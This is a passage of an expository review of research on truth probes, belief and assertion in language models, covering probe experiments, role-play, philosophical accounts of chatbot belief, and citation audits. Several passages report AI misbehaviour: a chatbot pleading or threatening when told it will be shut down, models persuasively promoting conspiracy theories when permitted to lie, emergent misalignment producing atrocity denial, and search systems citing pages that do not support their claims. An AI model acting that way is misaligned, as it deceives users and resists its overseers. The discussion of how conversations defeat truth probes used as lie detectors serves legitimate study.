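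The older probes often classified the statements about made-up places as true or false, with high confidence. They also worked poorly when moved from one subject to another, and in some settings did worse than simply asking the model. But models overused one answer when asked. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, said "false" too often. The new probe worked best across subjects, and the directions it found for "true" and "false" were far from exact opposites. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models carry a third signal, distinct from both true and false.

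The asymmetry between truth and falsehood may just be another consequence of the third cluster, "neither", rather than an independent finding. If the vectors for true, false and neither form three clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the direction that separates "true" from the rest and the direction that separates "false" from the rest will be 120 degrees apart instead of 180.

A probe can also detect something that the network never uses. To test whether the network uses the direction for "true", the researchers shifted the vector just before the last word of a statement along that direction and measured the change in the model's predictions. The correct word gained more probability than a random word of the same length, by 0.44 standard deviations with their direction and 0.16 with one found by Marks and Tegmark's method. The network seems to use these directions when it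 predicts text, although the effect is moderate.

The meaning of the third signal is less clear. Every statement in the "neither" group contains made-up names, so the probe might be detecting unfamiliar names rather than a missing truth value. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge the need to test the idea on more natural examples, such as events that happened after a model's training.

### Invented names and familiar fiction

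Models internally distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) studied Pythia, a series of base models whose public training text let them count how often each name appeared. They wrote sentence openings such as "Allan Peiper was born in," which names a real Australian cyclist, and then replaced the real name with a similar-sounding invented one. Depending on the type of fact, the typical real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times in the training text, and the typical invented name at most twice. In models with more than 2 billion weights, a linear probe on the model's activity at the end of the name generally ranked a real name above an invented one more than 90 percent of the time.

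People who don't know where a cyclist was born can give a vaguer answer, such as "Australia" or "his home town." The models strongly preferred specific places, whether or not the person's name was real, even when Srinivas and colleagues offered correct but more general alternatives. The network contained information that would have justified caution, but it had little effect on the output. That isn't surprising in a base model, because in ordinary text "was born in" usually comes before a specific place, whoever the person is. Post-training could in principle make the output reflect that information, for example by penalizing wrong guesses.

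Fiction is a different case because a place like Hogwarts is familiar even though it doesn't exist. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared fictional and wholly invented things in 21 models. "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" is fictional, and is true in the cartoon series it comes from. "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" is wholly invented, like the statements about Staakess. They placed a hundred statements of one kind before a question asking whether an ordinary factual statement, such as one locating Surat in India, was true, false or neither.

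After a hundred statements about invented cities, the typical model stopped accepting about half of the true statements about real cities that it had accepted before (51 or 53 percent, depending on how the names were made up). After statements about fictional cities, it stopped accepting 27 percent, or 17 percent if the statements were all true in their stories. For word meanings, the figures were 49 and 67 percent with invented words and 34 and 29 percent with fictional ones. The difference between invented and fictional was weaker for medicines.

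A person given a page of unexplained claims about Norminsk might also wonder what "correct" meant on the next line. Bikini Bottom is less confusing because it appears in many texts about a cartoon that the model has processed, and the model can ignore it without changing its answer about Surat. Similarly, in reality drift, training on false documents made models much more likely to accept an unknown mineral than Hogwarts. The result also resembles the direct links to the concept of fiction that Gander and colleagues propose for people. But Dies and colleagues measured familiarity, and familiar names could affect a model's answers less even if the model doesn't represent them as fictional.

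In a version with probes, they retrained a probe with the fictional or the invented statements relabeled as true, then counted how many true statements it no longer classified as true. The losses stayed below 2 percent for cities, 4 percent for medicines and 8 percent for words. This shows that true statements form a group that a probe can keep together even when it has to include other statements. It doesn't show that models are more stable internally than in their answers, because only the labels changed and the model stayed the same.

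None of this shows how a model handles what is true *in* a story. Poulis and colleagues cite Zhuofan Ying and others (2026), who found that the differences between empirical, logical and fictional truth limit how far a truth direction carries over. If so, the network doesn't represent "Frodo returned to the Shire" in the same way as a fact about the Moon landing. Lewis would expect this, because on his account the sentence about Frodo has an unspoken prefix that changes what would make it true.

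### What could happen and what could not

People can recognize some fiction by its impossible events, such as a broom flying. For a model to do this, its internal activity would have to reflect what is possible as well as what is common in text. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looked for this using four kinds of event: chilling a drink with ice (probable), with snow (improbable), with fire (impossible) or with yesterday (nonsensical).

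They took pairs of sentences that differed in this way, subtracted one sentence's vector from the other's, and averaged the differences to get a direction for each pair of categories. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence lay further along the direction. In models with at least 2 billion weights, this worked as well as comparing the probabilities of the two sentences, and often much better. The directions also generalized to new kinds of examples. A direction derived from violations of physics, such as baking a cake inside a freezer, helped classify violations of biology, such as a person about to be born with two wings.

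Lepori and colleagues then compared the models with people. They used each sentence's position along three such directions to predict what share of people would call the event possible, after fitting the prediction to people's answers about other events. They did the same with the probability of the sentence. These are some of the results for Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google:

| Someone is about to … | People who said "possible" | Predicted from internal directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
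|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The internal directions separate five hours from five years, which the sentence probabilities hardly do. They also place five days, a case people disagree about, between the two.

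During training, one model first separated nonsense from everything else, then the probable from the impossible, then the probable from the improbable, and last the improbable from the impossible. Young children also struggle with that last distinction. The parallel is suggestive, but it may show only that any learner takes longer to make finer distinctions.

A model with these directions can do something like the reasoning from content that Gander and colleagues describe but, like people, it will fail on realistic fiction and plausible lies.

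### How context moves the scores

Most of these experiments used isolated sentences, while chatbots work with long conversations. Context should have some effect, since one sentence can make the next more or less likely to be true. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that models take supporting and contradicting sentences into account, but that sentences that should have made no difference also moved a statement considerably along the truth direction. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that adding context generally increased the distance between true and false statements. Context can therefore improve the separation overall while still moving individual statements in the wrong direction.

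One reason to expect this sensitivity is that a model, like the small network that Ravfogel and colleagues trained, can predict better by tracking how truthful the text has been so far. The signal may therefore concern the surrounding text as well as the single sentence.

A model's support for some claims is more stable than its support for others. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that rates "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally highly but also rates "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, so its support for the claim about Norway is more fragile. They measured stability with a probe that scores sentences of the form "Given x, P," where P is the claim and x is any other statement that the model doesn't reject. The stability of P is the share of these statements that leave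 its score above a threshold. Across 12 models with up to 72 billion weights, a typical model's average stability was 0.88 for claims about cities, 0.74 for words and 0.71 for medicines.

They then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among claims that started with similar scores, the less stable ones moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. You therefore can't tell from a single probe score, or a single confident answer, how easily the next message could change it.

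### Playing Darwin

A chatbot playing a character can also say false things that suit the character. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether the probe scores change along with what the model says. They used ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five character types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each character, they collected false statements the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Their main model was Llama 3.3 70B.

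The simplest way to assign a role was an instruction describing the life, style and knowledge of a character such as Darwin. When asked who it was, the model always answered in character. The instruction lowered the probe scores for every kind of statement, including true ones. On the probe's raw scale, before σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1, false statements the character would have believed fell by 0.91 on average, while false statements the character would have rejected fell by 1.88. The role therefore affects the network's internal state, but it doesn't make the probe group Darwin's errors with true statements.

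Sturgeon and colleagues also trained the models further. One method trained them on 300 answers in the character's voice. A more thorough method, called Open Character Training, trains the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character's voice and worldview, then trains it on self-descriptions in character. For comparison, they included emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model give malicious answers on unrelated subjects.

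They put the probe scores for trained models on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also had the model assert a false claim, then asked "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," and separately tested whether it would reason from the claim in a later question. For Llama, the results were:

| Training | Rise in probe score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
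|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In the smaller Qwen3 8B, the probe scores rose by 0.04, 0.09 and 0.15. So a model trained on answers in character talks like Darwin but usually gives up Darwin's mistakes when someone questions them. The other two kinds of training change what the model says and, to some extent, the activity that the probe measures.

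The rows aren't strictly comparable. The figure for Open Character Training is the rise relative to other false statements on similar topics. The figure for emergent misalignment comes from different claims, mainly denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. Scores for neutral claims hardly moved. The 300 in-character answers were to general questions, such as which smell brings back memories, so they contained little that would change how the model represents claims about the aether. Even a rise of 0.28 leaves these falsehoods much closer to the average falsehood than to the average truth.

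Training can also rotate the truth direction. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine between the original and new directions was 0.82 after training on in-character answers, 0.58 after emergent misalignment and 0.40 after Open Character Training. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore trained a new probe for each changed model. Anyone who kept using the old probe might mistake a rotation of the direction for a change in which statements the model represents as true.

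Another probe, trained as a check, was 95 percent accurate at separating the false statements a character would have believed from those the character would have rejected. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. The model seems to represent what Darwin would have accepted separately from what is true, much as a historian distinguishes the two.

The probe scores also weakly predicted behavior. In the models trained on in-character answers, the chance that a model would stand by a claim rose from about 7 percent when the claim's score was one standard deviation below average to 27 percent when it was one standard deviation above.

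### Answers that change sides

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues, including Shanahan, (2026) reached what seems to be the opposite result. They asked Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion weights, questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They then added "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer and recorded the vector at that word. They measured the margin, which is the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the other answer, summed over all questions. A negative margin means that the probe gave the non-factual answers a higher total score than the factual ones.

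First, they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The margin became negative. This suggested that the probe was tracking the answer expected of the model, which is normally the factual one. They therefore retrained the probe on data that included opposite-day examples, so that it had to find a direction that stayed the same when the expected answers were reversed.

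They then replayed scripted conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. In another, it discusses whether it is conscious. The improved probe's margin for basic science stayed positive throughout, but its margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative, so the answers labeled false now lay on the factual side. Gemma's own accuracy on questions about chakras also fell from 78 percent to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99 to 95 percent.

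The labels are debatable in the conversation about consciousness, because a denial of conscious experience counts as the factual answer. This objection applies less to the chakra questions. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, but the effect was large. It was weaker in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-weight one, so it may grow with a model's size.

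In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. The scores swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn, which looks more like playing a part than learning something new about consciousness.

Stories changed the scores much less than the conversations did. When a user asked for science fiction and the model replied with a tale about a civilization inside the sun, the scores for related questions barely moved. A story about a conscious language model that shared Gemma's name moved them somewhat more. Gemma responds differently to the same sort of content depending on whether the text presents it as a story or as Gemma's own side of a conversation. This resembles Searle's distinction between a storyteller, who doesn't vouch for the words, and a speaker who does.

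The result weakens the case for using a truth probe as a lie detector, because a probe that works on isolated questions could classify the answers about chakras as true just when the conversation has gone wrong.

### Whether the two results conflict

Sturgeon and colleagues found that a model playing Darwin still scored Darwin's errors, such as his belief in the aether, as false. Lampinen and colleagues found that a model playing a believer in chakras scored the believer's errors as true. The most important difference is probably the text that came before the measurement. The instruction to play Darwin doesn't mention the aether, whereas the model's scripted turns in the other conversation contained one claim after another about chakras. Lampinen and colleagues saw the scores reverse only for the topic under discussion, while scores for general science questions hardly moved. Darwin's aether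 is closer to those general questions.

The two groups also measured the model's activity at different points in the conversation. Sturgeon and colleagues measured it on a statement made by the user, which the character is free to reject. Lampinen and colleagues measured it on the "Yes" or "No" in the model's own answer, where it may reflect what the character ought to reply. This can't fully explain why the results differ, because Sturgeon and colleagues report much the same results when they put the statement in the model's turn. Model size doesn't explain it either, because Llama 3.3 70B is the larger model, and in Gemma the larger versions changed more.

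The results are therefore compatible. Playing a role seems to leave most of what the model has learned in place, while its answers on a subject the character has already argued about come to match the character's views. To test this directly, researchers could have the model defend the aether as Darwin for several turns, then take both measurements. If the user's statement still scored as false while the model's "Yes" scored as factual, the network would be representing the truth separately from the character's views. If both scored as true, the finding about Darwin would hold only for characters who haven't yet begun to argue.

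## Whether a model can believe, assert or be indifferent to truth

A truth probe can show that a network's activity differs between true and false statements. That doesn't settle whether a model believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Shanahan argued in 2022 that a base model believes nothing at all, and the argument has four premises:

- A base model only predicts sequences of words.
- Sentences that state something are not special to it. Only the people who wrote the training text, or who ask the questions, see their connection with truth.
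- Whatever mechanisms develop inside a model, they cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth of the words it predicts.
- Nothing counts as a belief about the world without the ability to revise beliefs in light of evidence from the world, and a bare model has no access to the world.

Shanahan thinks it is a category mistake to say that a model knows where Burundi is because it predicts the word "Burundi." A model can learn that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle," but nobody can know *that twinkle twinkle little*, because those words don't state anything. The idea of belief at least makes sense for a whole chatbot, though Shanahan still says a simple one has no beliefs.

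People can still say that a chatbot knows things, just as they say that a watch doesn't realize the clocks have changed. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of talking the intentional stance. Shanahan thinks it is harmless with watches, because nobody takes it seriously enough to ask the watch to get it right next time.

### What a predictor has to do

"Predicts sequences" describes a model's task, but not how the model does it. Marks and colleagues give the example of a text containing the problem 347 × 28 and the start of a worked solution. There are far too many such problems for the training text to contain them all, so a model that reliably predicts the solutions has to multiply somehow. The nursery rhyme shows only that some predictions require no more than remembering words.

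*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) also argues from the training task. Developers train a model to predict tokens throughout training, so, according to the paper, any beliefs it has are about correlations between tokens, and any intention it has is to predict the next one. This inference is weak, since a bookmaker may care only about setting profitable odds and still need beliefs about horses and wet ground to do it. Whether a network's internal states are about tokens or Burundi depends on what they respond to and how the network uses them, and the training task does not settle this.

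There is also some evidence that a model processes statements in a special way. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found separate internal signals for true statements, false ones and those that are neither, and shifting the model's activity along the "true" direction changed which word it predicted. But they compared statements only with other statements, not with questions or lines of verse.

### Truth at second hand

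The same signals count against the premise that a model's mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth. Shanahan could reply that the signals track what the training text supports, which is usually but not always the truth. He similarly points out that a model that describes pictures may produce "This is a picture of a dog" because there is a kennel in the picture.

The reply is correct, but it applies to people too. Alice's belief that the Battle of Hastings was in 1066 depends on what her schoolbook said. If the chronicles were all forgeries, she would be wrong and would probably never find out. Her belief is still sensitive to the truth in an ordinary sense, because if the battle had been in 1067, the chroniclers would have recorded that date and the schoolbook would have repeated it. A similar chain connects the border of Burundi to the model's weights, through surveyors, mapmakers and the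 training text.

Some philosophers deny that this chain is the right kind. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, remarks that they seldom explain why training on human writing doesn't connect a machine to the things people were writing about. One suggestion, drawn from the philosopher David Kaplan, is that each link must be an intentional repetition of a word, and a machine doesn't intend to repeat anything. That may affect whether the machine's words refer to Burundi, but it matters less to whether the network's activity depends on where Burundi is.

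A model can be sensitive to the truth through other people's texts without having access to the world. In April 2018, the king of Swaziland renamed the country Eswatini. A model whose training text ended in 2017 will keep producing "Swaziland," like an atlas printed that year, while a person can hear the news and stop using the old name.

If somebody puts the news in the prompt, the model will probably use the new name until the conversation ends. Whether this is enough for belief is debatable. A man who can no longer form lasting memories because of a brain injury will accept that Swaziland has a new name and forget it within minutes, but we would still say he has beliefs about Africa. So belief can't require the ability to revise beliefs permanently. Unlike a bare model, however, the man can look for evidence himself.

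This makes the premise about evidence the strongest of the four, but that premise concerns what developers have connected a model to. Shanahan conceded that talk of belief becomes "more compelling" for a system that regularly consults a reliable website and corrects its model accordingly. Shanahan later wrote in *Large Language Models*, an overview of this work, that the missing ability "isn't an inherent limitation."

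### Bluffing

Suppose a chatbot wrongly gives May 4 as the birthday of a little-known cyclist. There are at least four ways to describe what it has done.

*ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. A Language Log post about the paper, also titled *ChatGPT is bullshit*, quotes Frankfurt as saying that bullshitters may not deceive anyone about the facts, but they necessarily try to deceive people about what they are doing. For example, a student who talks through an oral exam about a novel he hasn't read may get some of it right, but he hides the fact that he is bluffing.

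A program without intentions can't hide anything in this sense, so Hicks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Humphries explains in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit* that hard bullshit requires an attempt to deceive people about the nature of the enterprise, while soft bullshit is anything produced without regard for the truth.

If chatbots produce soft bullshit, their true and false answers should come from the same process and sound equally confident. The birthday example fits this prediction well. Kalai and colleagues argued that the usual tests reward models for guessing, much as exams reward students for it. The prediction also fits the base models that Srinivas and colleagues studied, which gave birthplaces for invented people although their internal activity distinguished invented names from real ones.

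The description fits less well when a regard for accuracy changes what a model produces. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it. When the instructions allowed lying, the models could substantially raise belief in the theories as well as lower it. Instructing the models to give only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting the theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to do so.

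An instruction to be accurate can change the content of an argument only if something in the system distinguishes accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The drop in persuasion is indirect evidence of this, because less persuasive arguments don't necessarily contain fewer falsehoods. The instruction may also have made the models sound more hesitant. Still, the drop is hard to explain if models have no regard for truth in any sense.

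Models can bullshit but don't have to. If bullshitting means answering a factual question without assessing the answer, a system isn't bullshitting when it looks up the cyclist's birthday and compares it with its draft, even if the same network writes the sentence.

### Make-believe

Mallory thinks that the chatbot hasn't said anything about the cyclist. According to widely held theories of language, words have meaning because speakers have the right causal connection to things, intend to communicate, or follow conventions they could have broken. Chatbots seem to meet none of these conditions. But people obviously learn from them. Someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and hears "Ouagadougou" has learned what the capital is.

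Mallory explains this with Walton's theory of make-believe. In Searle's account of fiction, the author pretends, but Mallory says that with a chatbot the user does, by treating the output as a prop and imagining that a character has answered. The prop doesn't need an author with the right intentions, just as an actor can use a banana as a dagger whatever the farmer intended when he grew it.

People can also use make-believe to learn about the real world. Calling Italy a boot helps someone find the town of Crotone, which is on the arch of the foot. Mallory thinks people use a pocket calculator in the same way. The calculator doesn't know any arithmetic, but its owner pretends to ask it questions, which is sensible because the marks it produces on its screen reliably match the correct answers.

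If this is right, users will behave like people at a play, who can be moved without being fooled. Mallory's example is ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it, and he took her request as a sign of delusion. Mallory replies that the secretary may just have wanted privacy, and that if she had really thought the program was a person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night.

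Mallory concedes that some people, such as those who argue with a chatbot on social media, mistake it for a person and aren't playing a game. A more serious limitation is that the theory doesn't predict when a chatbot will be wrong, so a user can't use it to decide whether to believe the cyclist's birthday. The theory applies equally to a calculator and a Ouija board, and Mallory leaves the difference between them to a study of how each device works.

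Mallory's account does help with the question of assertion. A parrot's brain may represent many things, but this doesn't give meaning to the words the parrot has learned to repeat. Similarly, a network could represent Burundi correctly without asserting anything. Under Searle's rules, asserting something commits the speaker to its truth. The philosopher Bernard Williams, whom Mallory cites, added that to assert something sincerely, a speaker must also be able to choose to assert it insincerely. A chatbot that abandons its claim as soon as someone asks "Are you sure?" shows little sign of commitment.

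### Playing a character

In a 2023 paper, Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds describe chatbots as playing roles. They think that if a user threatens to shut a chatbot down and it responds with a plea or a threat, the simplest explanation is that it is playing an AI in danger, a familiar character from science fiction. The underlying model keeps a range of possible characters open, and each randomly drawn token can favor some of them over others.

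The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues develops this idea. When a model writes a story about a man named David who secretly wants the same job as his former colleague Linda, we can sensibly discuss David's beliefs, even if the model has none. Marks and colleagues treat the Assistant as a character in the same way. On this view, any belief that the cyclist was born on May 4 belongs to that character.

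One example used to discuss the persona selection model is a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may want a knowledgeable character but not know the boiling point. The author may also be using the number to send readers a coded message that has nothing to do with the character. Only this last kind of case would count against the persona selection model.

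In the role-play experiments, a model told to play Darwin produced Darwin's errors while the probe still scored them as false, which is something like the case of the author who knows better. The cyclist's birthday is more like the case of the ignorant author, because the model plays a helpful expert but has no date for the expert to give.

This description correctly predicts some surprising behavior. Training a model to use archaic names for birds can lead it to state that the United States has 38 states, which was true only from 1876 to 1889. This error is expected if the training favors a nineteenth-century character. A character that draws on human examples might also describe itself as human. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a Claude model that ran a vending machine promised to deliver a customer's order itself, wearing a blazer and a red tie.

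Other errors don't suit any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologized and said it was correct. Marks and colleagues compare this to an actor with contradictory stage directions. They suggest that the network models the Assistant both as knowledgeable and as someone who answers "no" to questions that look like tricks. That may be right, but if bad acting can explain any error that doesn't fit the character, it is hard to say what would refute the theory. They say they don't know how complete the theory is.

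### Mistaken belief

The simplest description is that the model wrongly believes the cyclist was born on May 4. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a modest version of this view. People attribute beliefs to animals without supposing that those beliefs are exactly like their own, and they can do the same with language models. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further and defend attributing a broad range of mental states to AI systems, but they leave open whether any of these systems are conscious.

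One account of what would make such a claim true is interpretationism, which holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. This is the best defense of the view because it can be tested. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) quote a statement of interpretationism by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman and devise a test, but take no side on whether it is the right account of belief.

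The researchers gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. A model had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. The researchers used 16 prompts for each case, some to ask how likely something was and others to ask for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

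If a model has a belief about the case, a single number z between 0 and 1, its degree of belief, should be enough to predict all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision, Smolin and Wilder assumed that the probability p of "yes" follows

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × ln(z / (1 − z))

where a and b are fixed for each prompt, and b is positive. Suppose a bet wins two points if the player is the werewolf and loses one otherwise, so that it is worth taking if z is above one third. With the invented values a = 1.39 and b = 2, a model with z = 0.6 accepts the bet 90 percent of the time, one with z = 1/3 half the time, and one with z = 0.2 only 20 percent of the time.

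Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. They scored the predictions by how often the answers were ranked in the right order, where guessing would give 0.5. Scores were between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models and much lower for weaker ones. In the best models, a single stated probability was nearly as useful as all the other answers together. Giving z a second dimension didn't improve the predictions. For the strongest models, the method also worked well in an area not used to fit it.

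Wording affected weaker models more. They often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt called the action a bet, even when the stakes were equivalent. People do this too, so it doesn't rule out belief, but it makes attributing beliefs to these models less useful.

It may be more accurate to attribute a belief to a model in a particular conversation than to the model's weights. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case and asked for a probability after each one. About half of the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model had written, so two copies of a model can start from the same patient's records and reach different opinions. The chakra conversation that Lampinen and colleagues replayed also supports attributing beliefs this way.

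Skeptics can accept all of this and still deny that the number is a belief. But the test suggests how to tell a mistaken belief from a bluff. If the chatbot gives May 4 however the question is worded, works out the cyclist's age from that date and bets on it, attributing a belief to the chatbot predicts its behavior well. The models trained by Slocum and colleagues treated the false baking temperature in roughly this way. If the chatbot gives a different date each time, there is no belief to attribute, and "bullshit" is the better word. If it gives May 4 only while playing a certain character, the belief belongs at most to the character. More than one of the four descriptions may therefore apply to the same model, depending on the error.

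### What you believe and what is true

Understanding belief also involves recognizing that other people can be wrong. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested this in language models, and a larger version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. The researchers built 13 tasks, with 13,000 questions in all, from 1,000 sentences about subjects such as history and medicine, half of them true and half altered to be false. In one task, a user states "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true.

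The 24 models in the published study often failed to confirm that someone held a belief when the belief was false, and tended to correct the error instead. Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2 percent for true beliefs to 64.4 percent for false ones, and DeepSeek R1's from over 90 percent to 14.4 percent.

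The newer models, GPT-4o and those released after it, correctly attributed false beliefs to another person, such as Mary, 95 percent of the time, but to the user only 62.6 percent of the time. According to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the same models were over 90 percent accurate when asked whether statements were true.

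James Zou, the senior author, concluded that models lack a good mental model of their users. The results for Mary suggest a simpler explanation. People normally know what they believe, so "Do I believe that X?" is a strange question, and a model may treat it as a request to find out whether X is true. The question about Mary is hard to misread in this way.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found good evidence for this kind of confusion. They tested ten newer and older open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, on 18 ways of expressing a belief. The models were 28 points more accurate for true claims than for false ones with "I believe," and 50 points more accurate with "I vaguely remember." With "I seriously doubt," they were 14 points less accurate for true claims. This reversal is what one would expect if the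 models were judging the claim, because it is a mistake to doubt something true.

In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 43 percent of the responses consisted mainly of checking the claim. When the claim was false, these responses were right 25 percent of the time, and the others 76 percent. To find out whether the checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction that required or forbade it. The table shows the average accuracy for false claims:

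| The user's words | No added instruction | Instruction to check the claim | Instruction not to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe," "think," "suppose" or "am certain" | 48% | 37% | 81% |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33% | 25% | 62% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57% | 36% | 82% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69% | 61% | 81% |

A single instruction removed most of the errors for the ordinary verbs of belief, so the models could usually separate the user's belief from the facts when the task was clear, though they still failed about one time in five. Nguyen and Salim didn't test closed frontier models, which may behave differently.

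These errors are nearly the opposite of bullshit. The models answered a question about a person as if it were about the truth of a claim, perhaps because post-training had rewarded them for correcting mistakes. This is a serious fault in a chatbot that takes notes or records a patient's beliefs for a doctor. But the instruction that fixes it could also stop a chatbot from telling the patient that one of those beliefs is dangerous.

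## Systems that can search, calculate and measure

When a chatbot tells a patient that one of his beliefs is dangerous, it relies on what the model learned in training unless the system around the model can look the matter up. Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare model has no external reality to measure its words against, but said that a larger system might have one. Systems now search the web, run programs, submit proofs to a checker, process pictures, control robots and forecast events. Like Alice's atlas, each of these is a good check only if it could show that an answer is wrong, its errors have different causes from the model's, and the system changes the answer in response.

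### Search and citation

When a system searches, the model produces a query, a search engine returns pages, and software adds their text to the prompt. This can correct a model whose training text ended before Swaziland became Eswatini. It helps less with the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains, because many of the pages the model learned it from are still on the web. Searching does not change the model's weights, so the correction lasts only as long as the conversation.

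The answer usually comes with links, so readers can check it too. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested such links in *Cited but Not Verified*. They had 14 models search the web and write reports on research questions. Software matched each sentence with its links and fetched the pages, and another model judged whether each page was on topic and supported the specific facts in the sentence. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 94 to 100 percent of the links worked and 81 to 96 percent of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims.

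More searching made this worse. The researchers varied the number of tool requests that two of the models could make, and measured the share of claims that the cited pages supported:

| Maximum tool requests | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Onweller and colleagues think that a model with more pages to combine is more likely to mix up which information came from which page. But their method may exaggerate the problem. They applied a link at the end of a passage to every sentence before it that had no link, so a report with few links could score badly even if each link supported the sentence beside it. An unsupported claim may still be true, because the model may have learned it in training or found it on another page. Newer models may also do better than these two.

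Two audits of Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with search results, show how much the results depend on the method. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined 98,020 claims and found 89 percent of them consistent with the cited pages. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 12,175 statements on medical questions and put the figure at 47 percent. The audits covered different topics and used different automatic judges. The larger one also compared each claim with every page the summary cited, while the medical one used only the citations attached to the statement. The information may often be in one of the summary's sources but not in the one cited for that statement.

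The larger audit also found that 2.7 percent of the claims, or about 2,600, contradicted a page the system cited. In these cases the search had found a page that could have exposed the error, but the system cited it without changing the claim.

This can happen because a model's decision to attach a citation is partly separate from whether its statement came from the cited passage. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who found this separation when they studied the inside of a model that answers from retrieved documents. A student who writes an essay from memory and adds the footnotes afterward works in a similar way. The problem occurs even though models can extract facts from a document. In another study that the paper describes, GPT-4 Turbo, a fairly old model, answered eight questions about journal articles with 86 to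 98 percent accuracy.

Some systems also list pages that they never cite in the answer. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI search engines and research agents, warned that this gives a false impression that the answer has been validated. The references at the bottom of the College's article gave the same impression to the historians whom Wineburg and McGrew watched.

### Running code

A model can multiply 1,241 by 123 by writing a line of code for an ordinary program to run. If the model's draft contained GPT-3's wrong answer, comparing it with the program's result would reveal the mistake, because the program is very unlikely to make the same one.

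But the program calculates only what the model has written. In the birdseed problem, where a man needs a cup a day for December, January and February, a model might write 3 × 30. This gives 90, which happens to be right in most years, when the months have 31, 31 and 28 days. In a leap year he needs 91 cups, and running the same code again won't reveal the error. A model that writes both a program and its tests can build the same misunderstanding into both.

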